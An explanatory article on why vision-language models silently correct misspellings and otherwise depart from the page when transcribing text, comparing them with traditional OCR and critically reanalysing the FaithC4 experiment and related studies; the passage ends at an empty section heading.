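# Why multimodal language models reproduce text imperfectly

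## How a generative model reads a page and how its copy is scored

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into text that a computer can search, edit and store. Engineers have built reading machines since the 1910s, and by the 1950s dedicated devices matched the shapes on a page against stored templates. Most OCR software since then has done the same basic job of finding the marks and identifying the characters. A vision-language model (VLM) instead takes an image and a written instruction and generates text one piece at a time, as a chatbot does. Asked to transcribe a scanned page, it writes the text that its training makes most likely for that image, which is usually the text on the page.

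The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) defines OCR as faithful transcription. The output should contain all the visible text, notation and structure, and a reader should be able to check every element against the image. Anyone who normalises the text has to declare the convention. By this standard, a silent correction is an error even when it is sensible. An archivist copying a letter or a lawyer copying a contract needs the copy to keep any misspellings.

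VLMs have spread through document work all the same, for reasons that have little to do with spelling. A conventional pipeline runs separate components to find text, recognise it, rebuild tables and work out the reading order, and no later component can recover a region that the first one missed. A VLM can write out headings, paragraphs, tables and formulas in a single pass, already marked up. It also copes better with bad photographs. In scores that Li and colleagues collect, the conventional toolkit PP-StructureV3 drops from 84.7 on scanned pages to 38.0 on the same pages captured at a skew, while every generative system in the comparison stays above 85 under all five capture conditions. Handwriting can favour VLMs too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PP-OCRv6*, a report from the Chinese company Baidu on its own traditional OCR system, record 67.8% accuracy on English handwriting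 for their largest model and about 73% for two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (On Chinese handwriting the order reverses.)

Context gives VLMs part of their advantage. A letter under a coffee stain is often obvious from the rest of the word, and a model that has learned the patterns of the language well can supply it. But Li and colleagues point out that when compression, low resolution or an unfamiliar layout weakens the visual evidence, the same learned patterns can lead the model to produce text that the page does not support.

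### From image to text

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical VLM as a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between the two. Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, is a convenient example because the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) documents each part.

The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small square patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Successive layers mix information between these vectors, so the vector for a patch containing half an "m" also reflects the other half in the neighboring patch. The connector, a small two-layer network, then compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token, a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model processes visual tokens and text tokens in the same way, as one sequence.

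The number of visual tokens limits how much detail reaches the language model. In the Qwen models since Qwen2-VL, this number increases with image size, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) explains. For example, if a patch is 16 pixels wide and a scanned page measures 1,600 by 2,240 pixels, the encoder makes 14,000 patch vectors and the connector makes 3,500 visual tokens, about one for each character on a densely printed page. If the scan's width and height are halved, there are only 875 tokens for the same 3,500 characters, or one for every four characters. To give the language model more fine detail, Qwen3-VL uses a method called DeepStack, which adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model.

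The language model then produces the transcript token by token. A text token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{image},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{text so far})$$

The decoder, the part of the system that writes the output, takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text so far and repeats the step until it selects a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the steps. Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025), in *Handwritten Text Recognition*, write it as follows, with *x* for the image and *y* for the transcript:

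$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

In autoregressive decoding, each choice the decoder makes depends on the text it has already written, including any mistakes. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues note that during training the network usually receives the correct preceding text at every step. In use it receives its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it.

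Token size also matters. A common word such as "problem" is often a single token, but a model has to write "prbolem" in fragments and choose each one over the alternatives. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports consistent gains on two text-reading benchmarks for models that write byte by byte instead of in word pieces, and the method's advantage was clearest on fine-grained visual tasks of this kind.

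*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) looks for where reading happens inside the language model by comparing the network's internal activity on an image with its activity on the same image with the text removed. In Qwen3-VL, the difference matters most about halfway through the layers. In Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, which feed in the visual tokens at a single point, it matters most within the first quarter. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) traces full-page transcription to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the sequence to another. The model already uses many of these heads to find and copy passages of ordinary text, and further training on OCR mostly changes how much each head contributes, which suggests that a VLM specialized for OCR does not develop a separate mechanism for reading.

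The language model at the end of this path began as a text model. Alibaba's team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and kept the other two parts frozen. When it later trained all three parts together, it mixed in text-only data to maintain the model's language abilities. A VLM therefore applies a language prior to every page, which is a detailed estimate of which text is likely, whatever the image shows.

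The OCR training data may reinforce the prior. The Qwen report describes 30 million real-world samples whose labels came from OCR-specialised models and were refined by an earlier Qwen VLM, with no human annotation. When a labelling model corrects a spelling, the new model is trained to produce the corrected form.

### What ties traditional OCR to the page

Traditional OCR systems, such as Tesseract, docTR, Kraken and Baidu's PP-OCR, find text and recognise its characters without a large language model. The recent PP-OCRv6 has at most 34.5 million parameters. One network detects the lines of text and crops them out. A second scales each crop to a height of 48 pixels and reduces it to a row of narrow vertical slices. For each slice, it gives a probability to every character in a fixed dictionary and to a blank symbol, which means "no character here".

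The rule that turns slices into text goes by the name of connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks, so the slice labels `pp-r-bb-o-ll-e-m`, with hyphens for blanks, collapse to "prbolem". Several labellings collapse to the same string, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi\,:\,\mathcal{B}(\pi)=y}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi_t \mid x)$$

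Here π is one labelling of the *T* slices and 𝓑 is the collapsing rule. Unlike in the autoregressive formula, the probability of each label depends only on the image, not on the text so far.

A line with *T* slices can yield at most *T* characters, so the recogniser cannot add a sentence or repeat one for pages. It can also output only characters from its dictionary. *Beyond Recognition* (2026) describes a recogniser for Arabic manuscripts whose whole alphabet is 81 symbols and the blank, so it cannot switch to Latin letters or start writing HTML. A VLM can do both because its vocabulary covers every script and format in its training data. It can also add or repeat text because its decoding procedure does not track the number of characters on the page.

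*DTRNet* (2026) shows the effect of the decoding rule within one system for recognizing handwritten Chinese. The system describes each character as an arrangement of its component parts, and one test uses malformed characters, which a writer got wrong and which match no real character. With CTC, the system got 20.29% of the malformed test set right. With an autoregressive decoder in the same branch it got 1.44%, even though 99.84% of its outputs were well-formed descriptions, against 87.03% for CTC. The autoregressive version was turning malformed characters into normal ones. It was slightly better on correctly written characters, where that tendency helps.

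CTC weakens the pull of familiar words but doesn't remove it, because the network that produces the slice probabilities was itself trained on real words. In PP-OCRv6, for example, an autoregressive branch acts as an implicit language model during training, and the developers drop it at inference. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured the remaining pull by sorting standard test images of single words by how rare the word was and how unusual its letter sequences were. On the 474 images that were extreme in both respects, nine specialised recognisers scored 10 to 18 points lower than on mid-range words. PARSeq, an autoregressive recogniser, read VEICHLES as VEHICLES, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was higher on the rare words (0.93) than on the mid-range ones (0.89). SVTRv2, a CTC recogniser, scored 2.5 points higher than PARSeq on the rare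 words, the only gain over PARSeq from a single change that clearly exceeded statistical noise. SVTRv2 still scored about 10 points lower on rare words than on mid-range ones, and it could also misread VEICHLES as VEHICLES. The two recognisers differ in more than their decoders, so CTC may not account for all of the 2.5-point gain.

Baidu's report also includes a test for invented text. The largest PP-OCRv6 model passed 93.2% of it, while four VLMs passed 72.6% to 85.0%. The smallest PP-OCRv6 model passed 86.8%, barely beating the best VLM. The direction of these results agrees with the experiments above, but the size of the gap needs outside confirmation because Baidu was evaluating its own product on a private test.

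### How the prior can outweigh the page

Garrido-Munoz and colleagues start their account of recognition from Bayes' theorem. The best transcript *y* of an image *x* is the one that maximises P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*). The first factor is how well the transcript explains the image, and the second is how likely that text is in the first place. For two candidate readings of one word, this becomes a multiplication of odds:

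$$\frac{P(\text{problem} \mid x)}{P(\text{prbolem} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{problem})}{P(x \mid \text{prbolem})} \times \frac{P(\text{problem})}{P(\text{prbolem})}$$

Take a page on which someone has typed "prbolem". The numbers here are invented, to show the mechanism. Suppose the image favours "prbolem" over "problem" by 1,000 to 1, which sounds decisive. Suppose also that in ordinary English, at this point in the sentence, "problem" is 1,000,000 times as likely as "prbolem". Then

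$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1} = \frac{1{,}000}{1}$$

and the output is "problem", at odds of 1,000 to 1. Now suppose a sharper image favours the printed form by 100,000,000 to 1. The product becomes 1 to 100, and the misspelling survives. The prior is the same in both cases. The image has to beat it by enough, and for a rare string "enough" can be a great deal.

The prior also shifts with the surrounding text. The string "prbolem" is far more likely after "Common typing errors include" than after "We need to solve this", so the model would need less visual evidence to reproduce it.

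Separating the visual evidence from the language prior is an idealisation. Older handwriting recognisers often did keep the two apart, with a visual model for one and a language model for the other, and an engineer could reweight or remove the language model. Some instead restricted the output to a word list, which rules out misspellings such as "prbolem". A VLM computes a single next-token distribution in one network, so it has no separate prior to switch off, and its probabilities are not guaranteed to obey Bayes' theorem.

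There is some evidence that VLMs behave roughly as the example suggests. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, gave eleven open models pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder in place of a parrot. They measured how often the model's answer followed the image, and fitted

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{answer follows image}) = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

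where τ stands for the clarity of the image, π for the strength of the model's preference for the expected answer when it has no image at all, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so this is the same kind of sum as in the example, with a weight on each term. Both weights were reliably positive on ten of the eleven models, and most of the fits needed no further term for an interaction between clarity and prior.

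The result is weaker support than it may look, because the pictures show objects, not words. The two terms together explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so the formula describes a tendency and cannot predict a single answer. Blur made the models follow the image less, but sharpening an already clean picture did not make them follow it more. A better scan should help where the scan hides the letters, but it may do nothing for a misspelling that is already legible.

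That could happen if a model in effect gives the image too little weight. In powers of ten, the sharper image above contributes 8 in favour of "prbolem" and the prior contributes 6 in favour of "problem". If the model counts the image at 0.7 of its proper value (another invented number), the 8 shrinks to 5.6, and "problem" is favoured by about 2.5 to 1 on a page that a person could copy correctly.

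### Missing evidence and improbable evidence

The word "problem" can therefore appear wrongly in a transcript for two different reasons. Lee and colleagues distinguish them when they compare their experiment with an earlier study of blurred and covered documents.

Sometimes a stain covers the middle of the word, or the blur is so heavy that the image supports both readings about equally. The image odds are then close to 1 to 1, and the choice depends almost entirely on the prior. No reader could tell from that image which reading is correct, so the right response is to mark the passage as unreadable or uncertain, which is known as abstention. A model that fills the gap with a likely word may be correct, but nobody can verify the word from the page.

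In other cases the text is easy to read but improbable. If a page shows the letters p-r-b-o-l-e-m, the model should copy them rather than abstain. A model that writes "problem" has overridden what the image shows, as Lee and colleagues found many VLMs sometimes do.

A model can produce the same word by filling a gap where the text is unreadable or by overriding legible text, so a transcript alone cannot show which failure occurred, and experiments have to control the page. To study gap-filling, researchers degrade the image and check whether the model reports that it cannot read it. To study overriding, they keep the image sharp and change the text. Fixing one failure may not fix the other, since a model could learn to flag every blurred word and still "correct" legible ones.

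Compression blurs the distinction, because a word that is legible to a person can be missing from the language model's input if too few visual tokens represent the page.

### The kinds of departure

Suppose the page reads "The prbolem was solved on 14 May." A copy can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Departure | Example output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The prbolern was solved on 14 May. | One shape taken for another: "m" became "rn" |
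| Rewriting | The problem was solved on 14 May. | A more likely form replaced legible but unusual text |
| Paraphrase | The issue was resolved on 14 May. | Other words with much the same sense |
| Omission | The prbolem was solved. | Text on the page is absent from the copy |
| Invention | The prbolem was solved on 14 May by the committee. | The copy contains text that is not on the page |
| Repetition loop | The prbolem was solved was solved was solved … | A fragment repeats until the length limit stops it |

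Every OCR system misreads some text, and these errors are often easy to spot because they produce non-words such as "prbolern". Rewriting, paraphrase and invention produce fluent text, so a proofreader cannot detect them without the image. Researchers usually call output a hallucination when it is plausible but unsupported or contradicted by the page. This includes invention and, by most definitions, rewriting.

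Real errors do not always fit one row. A wrong surname may be a misreading of bad handwriting or a guess at a common name, and only a controlled test can show which. Li and colleagues cite evaluations that found phantom rows and collapsed columns in transcribed tables. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026), a study of printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, found that VLMs fell into repetition, emitted markup and wrote in the wrong script, while the traditional recognisers it tested made none of these errors. General-purpose models also sometimes refuse to transcribe a page.

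### Scoring the copy

To score a transcript, researchers compare it with a reference, the text they take to be correct. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one string into the other. The character error rate (CER) divides this number by the length of the reference:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{characters}}}$$

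*S*, *D* and *I* count the substitutions, deletions and insertions. The word error rate (WER) applies the same calculation to whole words:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{words}}}$$

Lee and colleagues also use edit-distance similarity (EDS), which rises as the copy improves. With *r* for the reference, *p* for the model's output and bars for length in characters,

$$\text{EDS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(r, p)}{\max(|r|, |p|)}$$

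If a page prints "prbolem" and the model silently corrects it to "problem", restoring the printed spelling takes two edits, deleting the "b" after the "o" and inserting one after the "r". On a page of 3,500 characters and 600 words, close to the average English page in the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, those two edits give a CER of 2 / 3,500, or about 0.06%. One wrong word in 600 gives a WER of about 0.17%, and the EDS is 0.9994. The misreading "prbolern" also amounts to two edits and one wrong word, so it gets almost the same scores, even though only the misreading is obvious to a reader. None of the three measures accounts for how an error changes the meaning, so a wrong digit in a date counts as only one edit.

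WER rises more than CER when small errors are scattered across a page, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Both can exceed 100%, because a model can insert more text than the page contains. If a repetition loop adds 7,000 characters to a perfect copy of the 3,500-character page, the CER is 200%. EDS divides by the length of the longer string, so it stays between 0 and 1; here it falls to 0.33. A single loop can dominate an average CER over many pages, so the average is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers included such pages.

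Scores also depend on how the text is prepared before comparison. Lee and colleagues flatten it, strip special characters and collapse white space so that formatting differences do not count as misread words. For Chinese, which does not put spaces between words, they count characters and report character error rate (CER) instead of word error rate (WER).

The choice of reference matters most. If the spelling in the reference has been corrected, "problem" scores a 0% error rate and the faithful "prbolem" counts as two edits. A reference with no unusual spellings does little to distinguish a model that relies on its prior from one that follows the image, because the page and the prior agree on nearly every word and both models score equally well. To tell them apart, researchers perturb the text by changing some of its characters, render the result as a clean image, and use the altered text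 as the reference.

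## Misspelled but legible words: the FaithC4 experiment

Lee and colleagues at Amazon published an experiment of this kind in July 2026. Their test set, FaithC4, contains 1,455 single-page documents: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The researchers chose passages that fill a page from C4, a large collection of web text, misspelled some of the words and rendered the passages in 9-point serif type.

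### How the misspellings work

Each page has an unaltered version and up to three altered ones. The scrambled version shuffles the inner letters of a word but keeps the first and last in place, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". The random version replaces every letter of a word with an arbitrary one ("xkpmewqi"). The look-alike version replaces some letters with others of similar shape ("stsndord"), including swaps such as "rn" for "m". The procedure alters only words of four or more letters and leaves numbers and codes unchanged.

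People reliably recognise scrambled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place, according to eye-tracking research summarised in *Word Form Matters* (2025). In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) suggest that language models cope with scrambled text partly because few English words differ only in the order of their middle letters, as "form" and "from" do. Random strings are a useful control because they have no original word to recover. A model that reproduces one incorrectly has misread it or lost its place, but cannot have corrected the spelling.

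Each altered version changes about 5% of the characters on the page. On the average English page of 599 words, that means 44 scrambled words, 46 look-alike words or 25 random ones. Roughly four letters change in each scrambled or look-alike word, far more than in an ordinary typo. In Chinese, Lee and colleagues altered blocks of four characters and left out scrambling.

Lee and colleagues ran 15 systems on these pages. Eight are general-purpose VLMs: Google's Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Five are OCR-specialised VLMs, and two, Tesseract and docTR, are traditional OCR systems. The general-purpose models all received the same short instruction to extract the text and output nothing else, with no mention of errors. The researchers excluded pages on which a system failed by refusing, looping or writing in the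 wrong script, and they compared a system's scores only on pages where it succeeded in every version. The figures therefore describe transcripts that a user would have no obvious reason to reject.

### The English results

The table gives each system's WER on the untouched English pages and the number of percentage points that each kind of misspelling added.

| System | Type | Clean WER | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
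|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR-specialised | 0.14% | +1.40 | +1.10 | +0.21 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR-specialised | 3.04% | +2.47 | +1.39 | +0.53 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | OCR-specialised | 1.48% | +3.19 | +1.70 | +0.64 |
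| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | General | 2.46% | +0.97 | +1.65 | +0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 0.22% | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 |
| Gemma4-E4B | General | 0.67% | +2.44 | +2.23 | +0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
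| Gemma4-E2B | General | 0.87% | +3.44 | +3.13 | +1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

On clean pages, Qwen3.5-4B is slightly more accurate than Tesseract, with a WER of 0.22% against 0.31%. Scrambling 44 words adds about 14 wrong words per page for Qwen3.5-4B and one for Tesseract. A test on clean pages would have missed most of this difference. Traditional OCR lost at most 0.72 points under any alteration, the OCR-specialised VLMs between 0.1 and 3.4, and the general-purpose VLMs up to 6.9.

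### Does the prior explain the ranking?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the damage increases with the strength of the language prior. On their account, traditional OCR has essentially no prior, training on documents weakens it in the OCR-specialised VLMs, and the general-purpose models keep all of it. But they inferred each system's prior from its kind of training and did not measure it, and the groups' losses overlap a great deal. Under scrambling, olmOCR-2 had a larger loss than six of the eight general-purpose models, while MinerU2.5-Pro stayed close to Tesseract.

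Gemini-3-Flash is hard to explain because it lost at most 0.23 points. There is no reason to think it has learned less English than Gemma, a family of much smaller open models from the same company, whose smallest model lost over 3 points. Missing pages don't explain the small loss either. Lee and colleagues scored Gemini-3-Flash on 456 of the 500 English pages without accounting for the other 44, but those pages would have needed about 25 points of extra error each to bring the model down to the level of Qwen3.5-4B.

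A strong prior does no harm if the image evidence is strong and the model gives it full weight. On that view the ranking depends on both the strength of the prior and the weight the model gives the image, but Lee and colleagues name only the prior. Their test of model size fits this account better than one based on the prior alone. If a larger language model has a stronger prior, the damage should grow with size, but it doesn't. Averaged over the three alterations, Qwen3.5 lost 1.6 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.8 at 2 billion, 1.3 at 4 billion and 1.2 at 27 billion. Qwen3-VL lost 0.9 points at 2 billion, 1.9 at 4 billion and 1.4 at 30 billion.

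An earlier version of the study by Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL at 4 billion and 235 billion parameters on academic papers and GitHub documents. On scrambled papers, word-level F1, a score that penalizes both missing and extra words, fell by 6.5 points for the large model and 11.4 for the small one. But when the large model got a scrambled word wrong, it restored the original word 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the small model.

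Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested directly whether the prior matters in *When VLMs Trust Context*. They generated 781 scenes containing a misspelled word, such as "ieopard" for "leopard", and asked 15 models to read it. They then used DistilGPT2, a small text-only language model, to estimate how much more likely the normal spelling was than the printed one. The models restored the normal spelling 20% of the time in the fifth of images where this gap was smallest, and 38% of the time in the fifth where it was largest. The correlation across all the images was a modest 0.26, and DistilGPT2 is only a stand-in for the priors of the models tested. Still, the effect is in the direction that Lee and colleagues propose. Even Gemini-3-Flash rewrote 11% of the misspelled words.

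The Chinese and Korean results fit the three-tier ranking poorly, although Lee and colleagues say it holds in both languages. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on altered pages than on clean ones, while Tesseract lost up to 0.70 points. LightOnOCR-2, an OCR-specialised model, lost up to 3.46 points, more than GPT-5.4-mini. The largest Chinese loss, 8.63 points for Gemma4-E2B, was measured only on the 255 of 500 pages that the model managed to transcribe in every version. In Korean, Tesseract lost 3.59 points to random syllables, more than any VLM did, and it already got 40% of the words wrong on clean pages. Gemini-3-Flash lost between 1.3 and 2.1 points in Korean, so its English result does not carry over.

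### How many words do models rewrite?

WER does not distinguish a corrected spelling from a misread letter, so Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on altered words into four classes. An error is "rewritten" if the output is the original word, and "close" if the output is within two character edits of the printed form, as ordinary misreadings are. An error is "moderate" if the output still shares at least half its characters with the printed form, and "wrong" if the output resembles neither form.

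Rewriting makes up 58.6% of olmOCR-2's errors on scrambled words and none of Tesseract's. Lee and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the scrambled words, but they must be shares of errors. Scrambled words make up 7.3% of the page, so correcting 58.6% of them would add about 4.3 points to the WER, and olmOCR-2's WER rose by only 3.42 points in all. The four classes also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for words that the model copied correctly.

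To get the rate per word, multiply it by the error rate on scrambled words, which was 4.81% for olmOCR-2:

$$0.586 \times 4.81\% \approx 2.8\%$$

The next table does the same for selected systems. The last two columns give the error rates for unaltered words on scrambled and clean pages.

| System | Errors on scrambled words | Rewritten, as share of those errors | Rewritten, as share of scrambled words | Errors on unaltered words, scrambled pages | Errors on clean pages |
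|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 7.89% | 1.34% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% | 3.76% | 0.42% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 2.93% | 0.40% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.7% | 1.1% | 1.66% | 0.36% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 2.18% | 0.35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 2.45% | 0.73% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 5.95% | 13.5% | 0.8% | 4.35% | 2.04% |
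| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.41% | 0.35% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.40% |

The models rank differently when rewrites are counted as a share of all scrambled words instead of a share of errors. LightOnOCR-2 has the second-highest share of rewrites among its errors, but it makes so few errors that it rewrites only about one scrambled word in a hundred. On an average page, olmOCR-2 copies about 42 of the 44 scrambled words exactly as printed and silently corrects about one, so rarely that a casual check could miss it.

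Some matches with the original word happen by chance. In the earlier version of the study, Tesseract returned the original word in about 15% of its errors on look-alike letters, although it lacks the prior that Lee and colleagues blame for rewriting. If the experimenter replaces "e" with "c" and the recogniser misreads the "c" as "e", it restores the original word without using a prior. Any rewriting rate for look-alike letters therefore needs a baseline for chance matches, which FaithC4 lacks.

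Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, built such a baseline for handwritten arithmetic. They assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from real pen strokes and counted how often a model wrote the correct 333 instead. They also measured how often each model confuses each pair of digits, and used those rates to calculate how many corrections misreading alone would produce. In their main test, where each model read 300 equations three times, nine of ten open VLMs made well over the expected number of corrections. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, made 41 against an expected 6. Among the newer commercial models, GPT-6 Luna made 31 against 4, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 against 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 against 2.9, too few to be conclusive. Models much newer than those in FaithC4 therefore still correct what they read, in about 1% to 8% of readings.

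The image seems to be essential to these corrections. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave the ten open models the same false equations as typed text to copy, none corrected more than 0.7% of them.

### Errors on the words that nobody changed

Most of the errors in FaithC4 are on correctly spelled words. On an average scrambled page, olmOCR-2 gets about 2 of the 44 scrambled words wrong and about 21 of the 555 untouched ones. At its clean-page error rate, it would get about 2 of the 555 wrong. Among general-purpose VLMs, Lee and colleagues report the largest increase for Qwen3-VL-4B under scrambling, where the error rate on unaltered words is 7.3 times the clean rate. For olmOCR-2, which they class separately, the same calculation gives about 9 times. The ratio is 1.2 for Gemini-3-Flash and between 1.2 and 2.7 for the two traditional systems.

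The WER losses in the first table therefore measure mostly this spread. Rewriting is a small part of them.

Lee and colleagues do not describe the errors on unaltered words. For most systems, the character-level scores suggest small slips inside words rather than lines dropped because a strange word made the model lose its place. Under scrambling, the WER of Qwen3-VL-4B rises by 3.31 points, or about 20 words per page, while its edit-distance similarity falls by 1.02 points, or about 36 characters. That is under two characters for each wrong word, whereas a missing word would account for about six.

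Models that rewrite more also tend to show more spread, so Lee and colleagues suspect a shared mechanism. The random pages complicate this, because the spread occurs there too, even though there is nothing to rewrite. On those pages, Qwen3-VL-4B makes errors on 1.39% of the unaltered words, compared with 0.40% on clean pages, and InternVL3.5-4B on 4.27%, compared with 1.34%. Each random page contains only 25 altered words, so a smaller spread is to be expected. Autoregressive decoding is another possible cause, since a transcript full of odd spellings may make further odd spellings more likely, but nobody has tested this on FaithC4.

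### Inside Qwen3-VL-4B

To find where rewriting arises, Lee and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-VL-4B, a 36-layer model. They highlighted one random word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model which word it was. They then repeated the question with the word scrambled, replaced at random or spelled with look-alike letters.

The FaithC4 experiment measured two quantities at every fourth layer and at the last layer. The attention weight on the highlighted patches indicates how much the model uses that part of the image as it begins its answer. The cosine similarity compares the layer's output for the altered word with its output for the correct word, both taken at the last position before the answer. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

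Attention to the word rises when the spelling is odd, so the model does not simply skip over it. For scrambled words, attention reaches 2.14 times the normal level at layer 4 and 1.93 times at layer 32, but dips to 0.79 at layer 12. The similarity stays above 0.999 through layer 12 and falls from layer 16 onwards. This agrees with *Where Vision Becomes Text*, which found that reading in Qwen3-VL matters most about halfway through the layers. At the last layer, the similarity is 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random strings.

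The model transcribed 96% of correct words as printed, compared with 76% of random strings, 69% of scrambled words and 63% of look-alikes. It restored the original in 4.9% of scrambled cases and 6.0% of look-alike cases, but never for random strings. Lee and colleagues sorted the scrambled words into four equal groups by similarity at the last layer, and 19 of the 20 rewrites fell in the group whose vectors had moved least. They report a rate of 4.66% for that group, but this divides the 19 rewrites by all 408 or so scrambled words. The rate within the group is about 19%.

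Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting depends on how far the misspelling shifts the internal representation, not on how much attention the word gets. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. It rests on 20 words, and the last layer at the last position is where the network chooses the first piece of its answer. If it is about to answer "problem" in both cases, the two vectors should be alike at that point whatever caused the answer. The similarity at layer 35 is therefore close to a description of the rewrite and can hardly explain it. A gap between rewritten and faithful words in the middle layers would be stronger evidence, but they break down the rewrites only by the last layer.

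To test whether the surrounding sum causes models to correct a written digit, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama blocked the part of the network that writes the answer from attending to the handwritten numbers on the left of the equals sign. In images where the sum favoured a different digit from the written one, corrections fell from 29.7% to 7.0% in one model and from 20.7% to 2.7% in another.

They also ran a cleaner test of whether the model had read the digit. They put an identical image of a handwritten digit in two equations, one where that digit was correct and one where another digit was. When transcribing the whole equation, ten models wrote the other digit 2 to 29 points more often in the second equation than in the first. When they were asked for only the single digit, the difference was 0 to 4 points. At least for arithmetic, then, many of the corrections arise while the model writes out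 the line, even though it can read the digit correctly when asked for it alone. Lee and colleagues make the same claim about spelling, but their probe provides weaker evidence for it than this test does for arithmetic.

### Wrong words from elsewhere on the page

In about 4% of the altered cases, the model's answer matched neither the printed word nor the original. Most of these answers were a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, which Lee and colleagues call context leakage. When an altered form of "coverage" was highlighted on a page about robocalls, the model answered "robocalls". For an altered "health" on an audiobook listing about the keto diet, it answered "keto". In each of their examples, the model gave the same wrong answer for all three kinds of misspelling.

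Lee and colleagues treat leakage as an extreme form of rewriting, in which the misspelling disrupts the word so badly that the model relies on the surrounding context instead. But the model also gave an unrelated answer for 2.8% of the correctly spelled words, so misspelling added only about a percentage point. An answer that stays the same whatever the letters are also suggests that the model failed to locate the highlighted word, rather than misread it. This kind of error may have no counterpart in ordinary transcription, where nobody asks for one highlighted word.

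### Long words and short ones

In the probe, Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote 8% to 10% of scrambled words of four, five and six letters (5, 6 and 7 words, respectively), 3% of those with seven letters (2 words), and none of the 138 with eight or more. Short words were clearly rewritten more often in this test, but the sample is too small to establish the clean cutoff between seven and eight letters that Lee and colleagues describe. Even with no rewrites among the 138 longer words, their true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

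Word length has the opposite effect in the scenes of Cheng and colleagues. Their 15 models rewrote 14% of words with four or five letters and 45% of words with ten or more, and every model showed the trend. The difference probably comes from the kinds of misspelling used. Scrambling shuffles all of a word's interior letters, so a long word ends up with more letters out of place and looks less familiar. Cheng and colleagues made small changes, such as doubling, dropping or substituting a letter, which leave a long word almost intact. The rate of rewriting may depend on how much of the familiar word is left. If so, FaithC4 understates the risk for ordinary typos in long words, which resemble the misspellings of Cheng and colleagues much more than they resemble "sdanartd".

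CHAOS-Bench, a test built on pages from academic papers, provides similar evidence. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) says the test changes one character in each of two or three words per page and counts how many of the altered words are preserved in the transcript. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B, a sibling of a model that copied 97% of FaithC4's scrambled words correctly, preserved 4% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench. The test counts a word as lost whatever the reason, and the small model also parses complex pages badly, so not all of the missing 96% are corrections.

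### Asking the model not to correct

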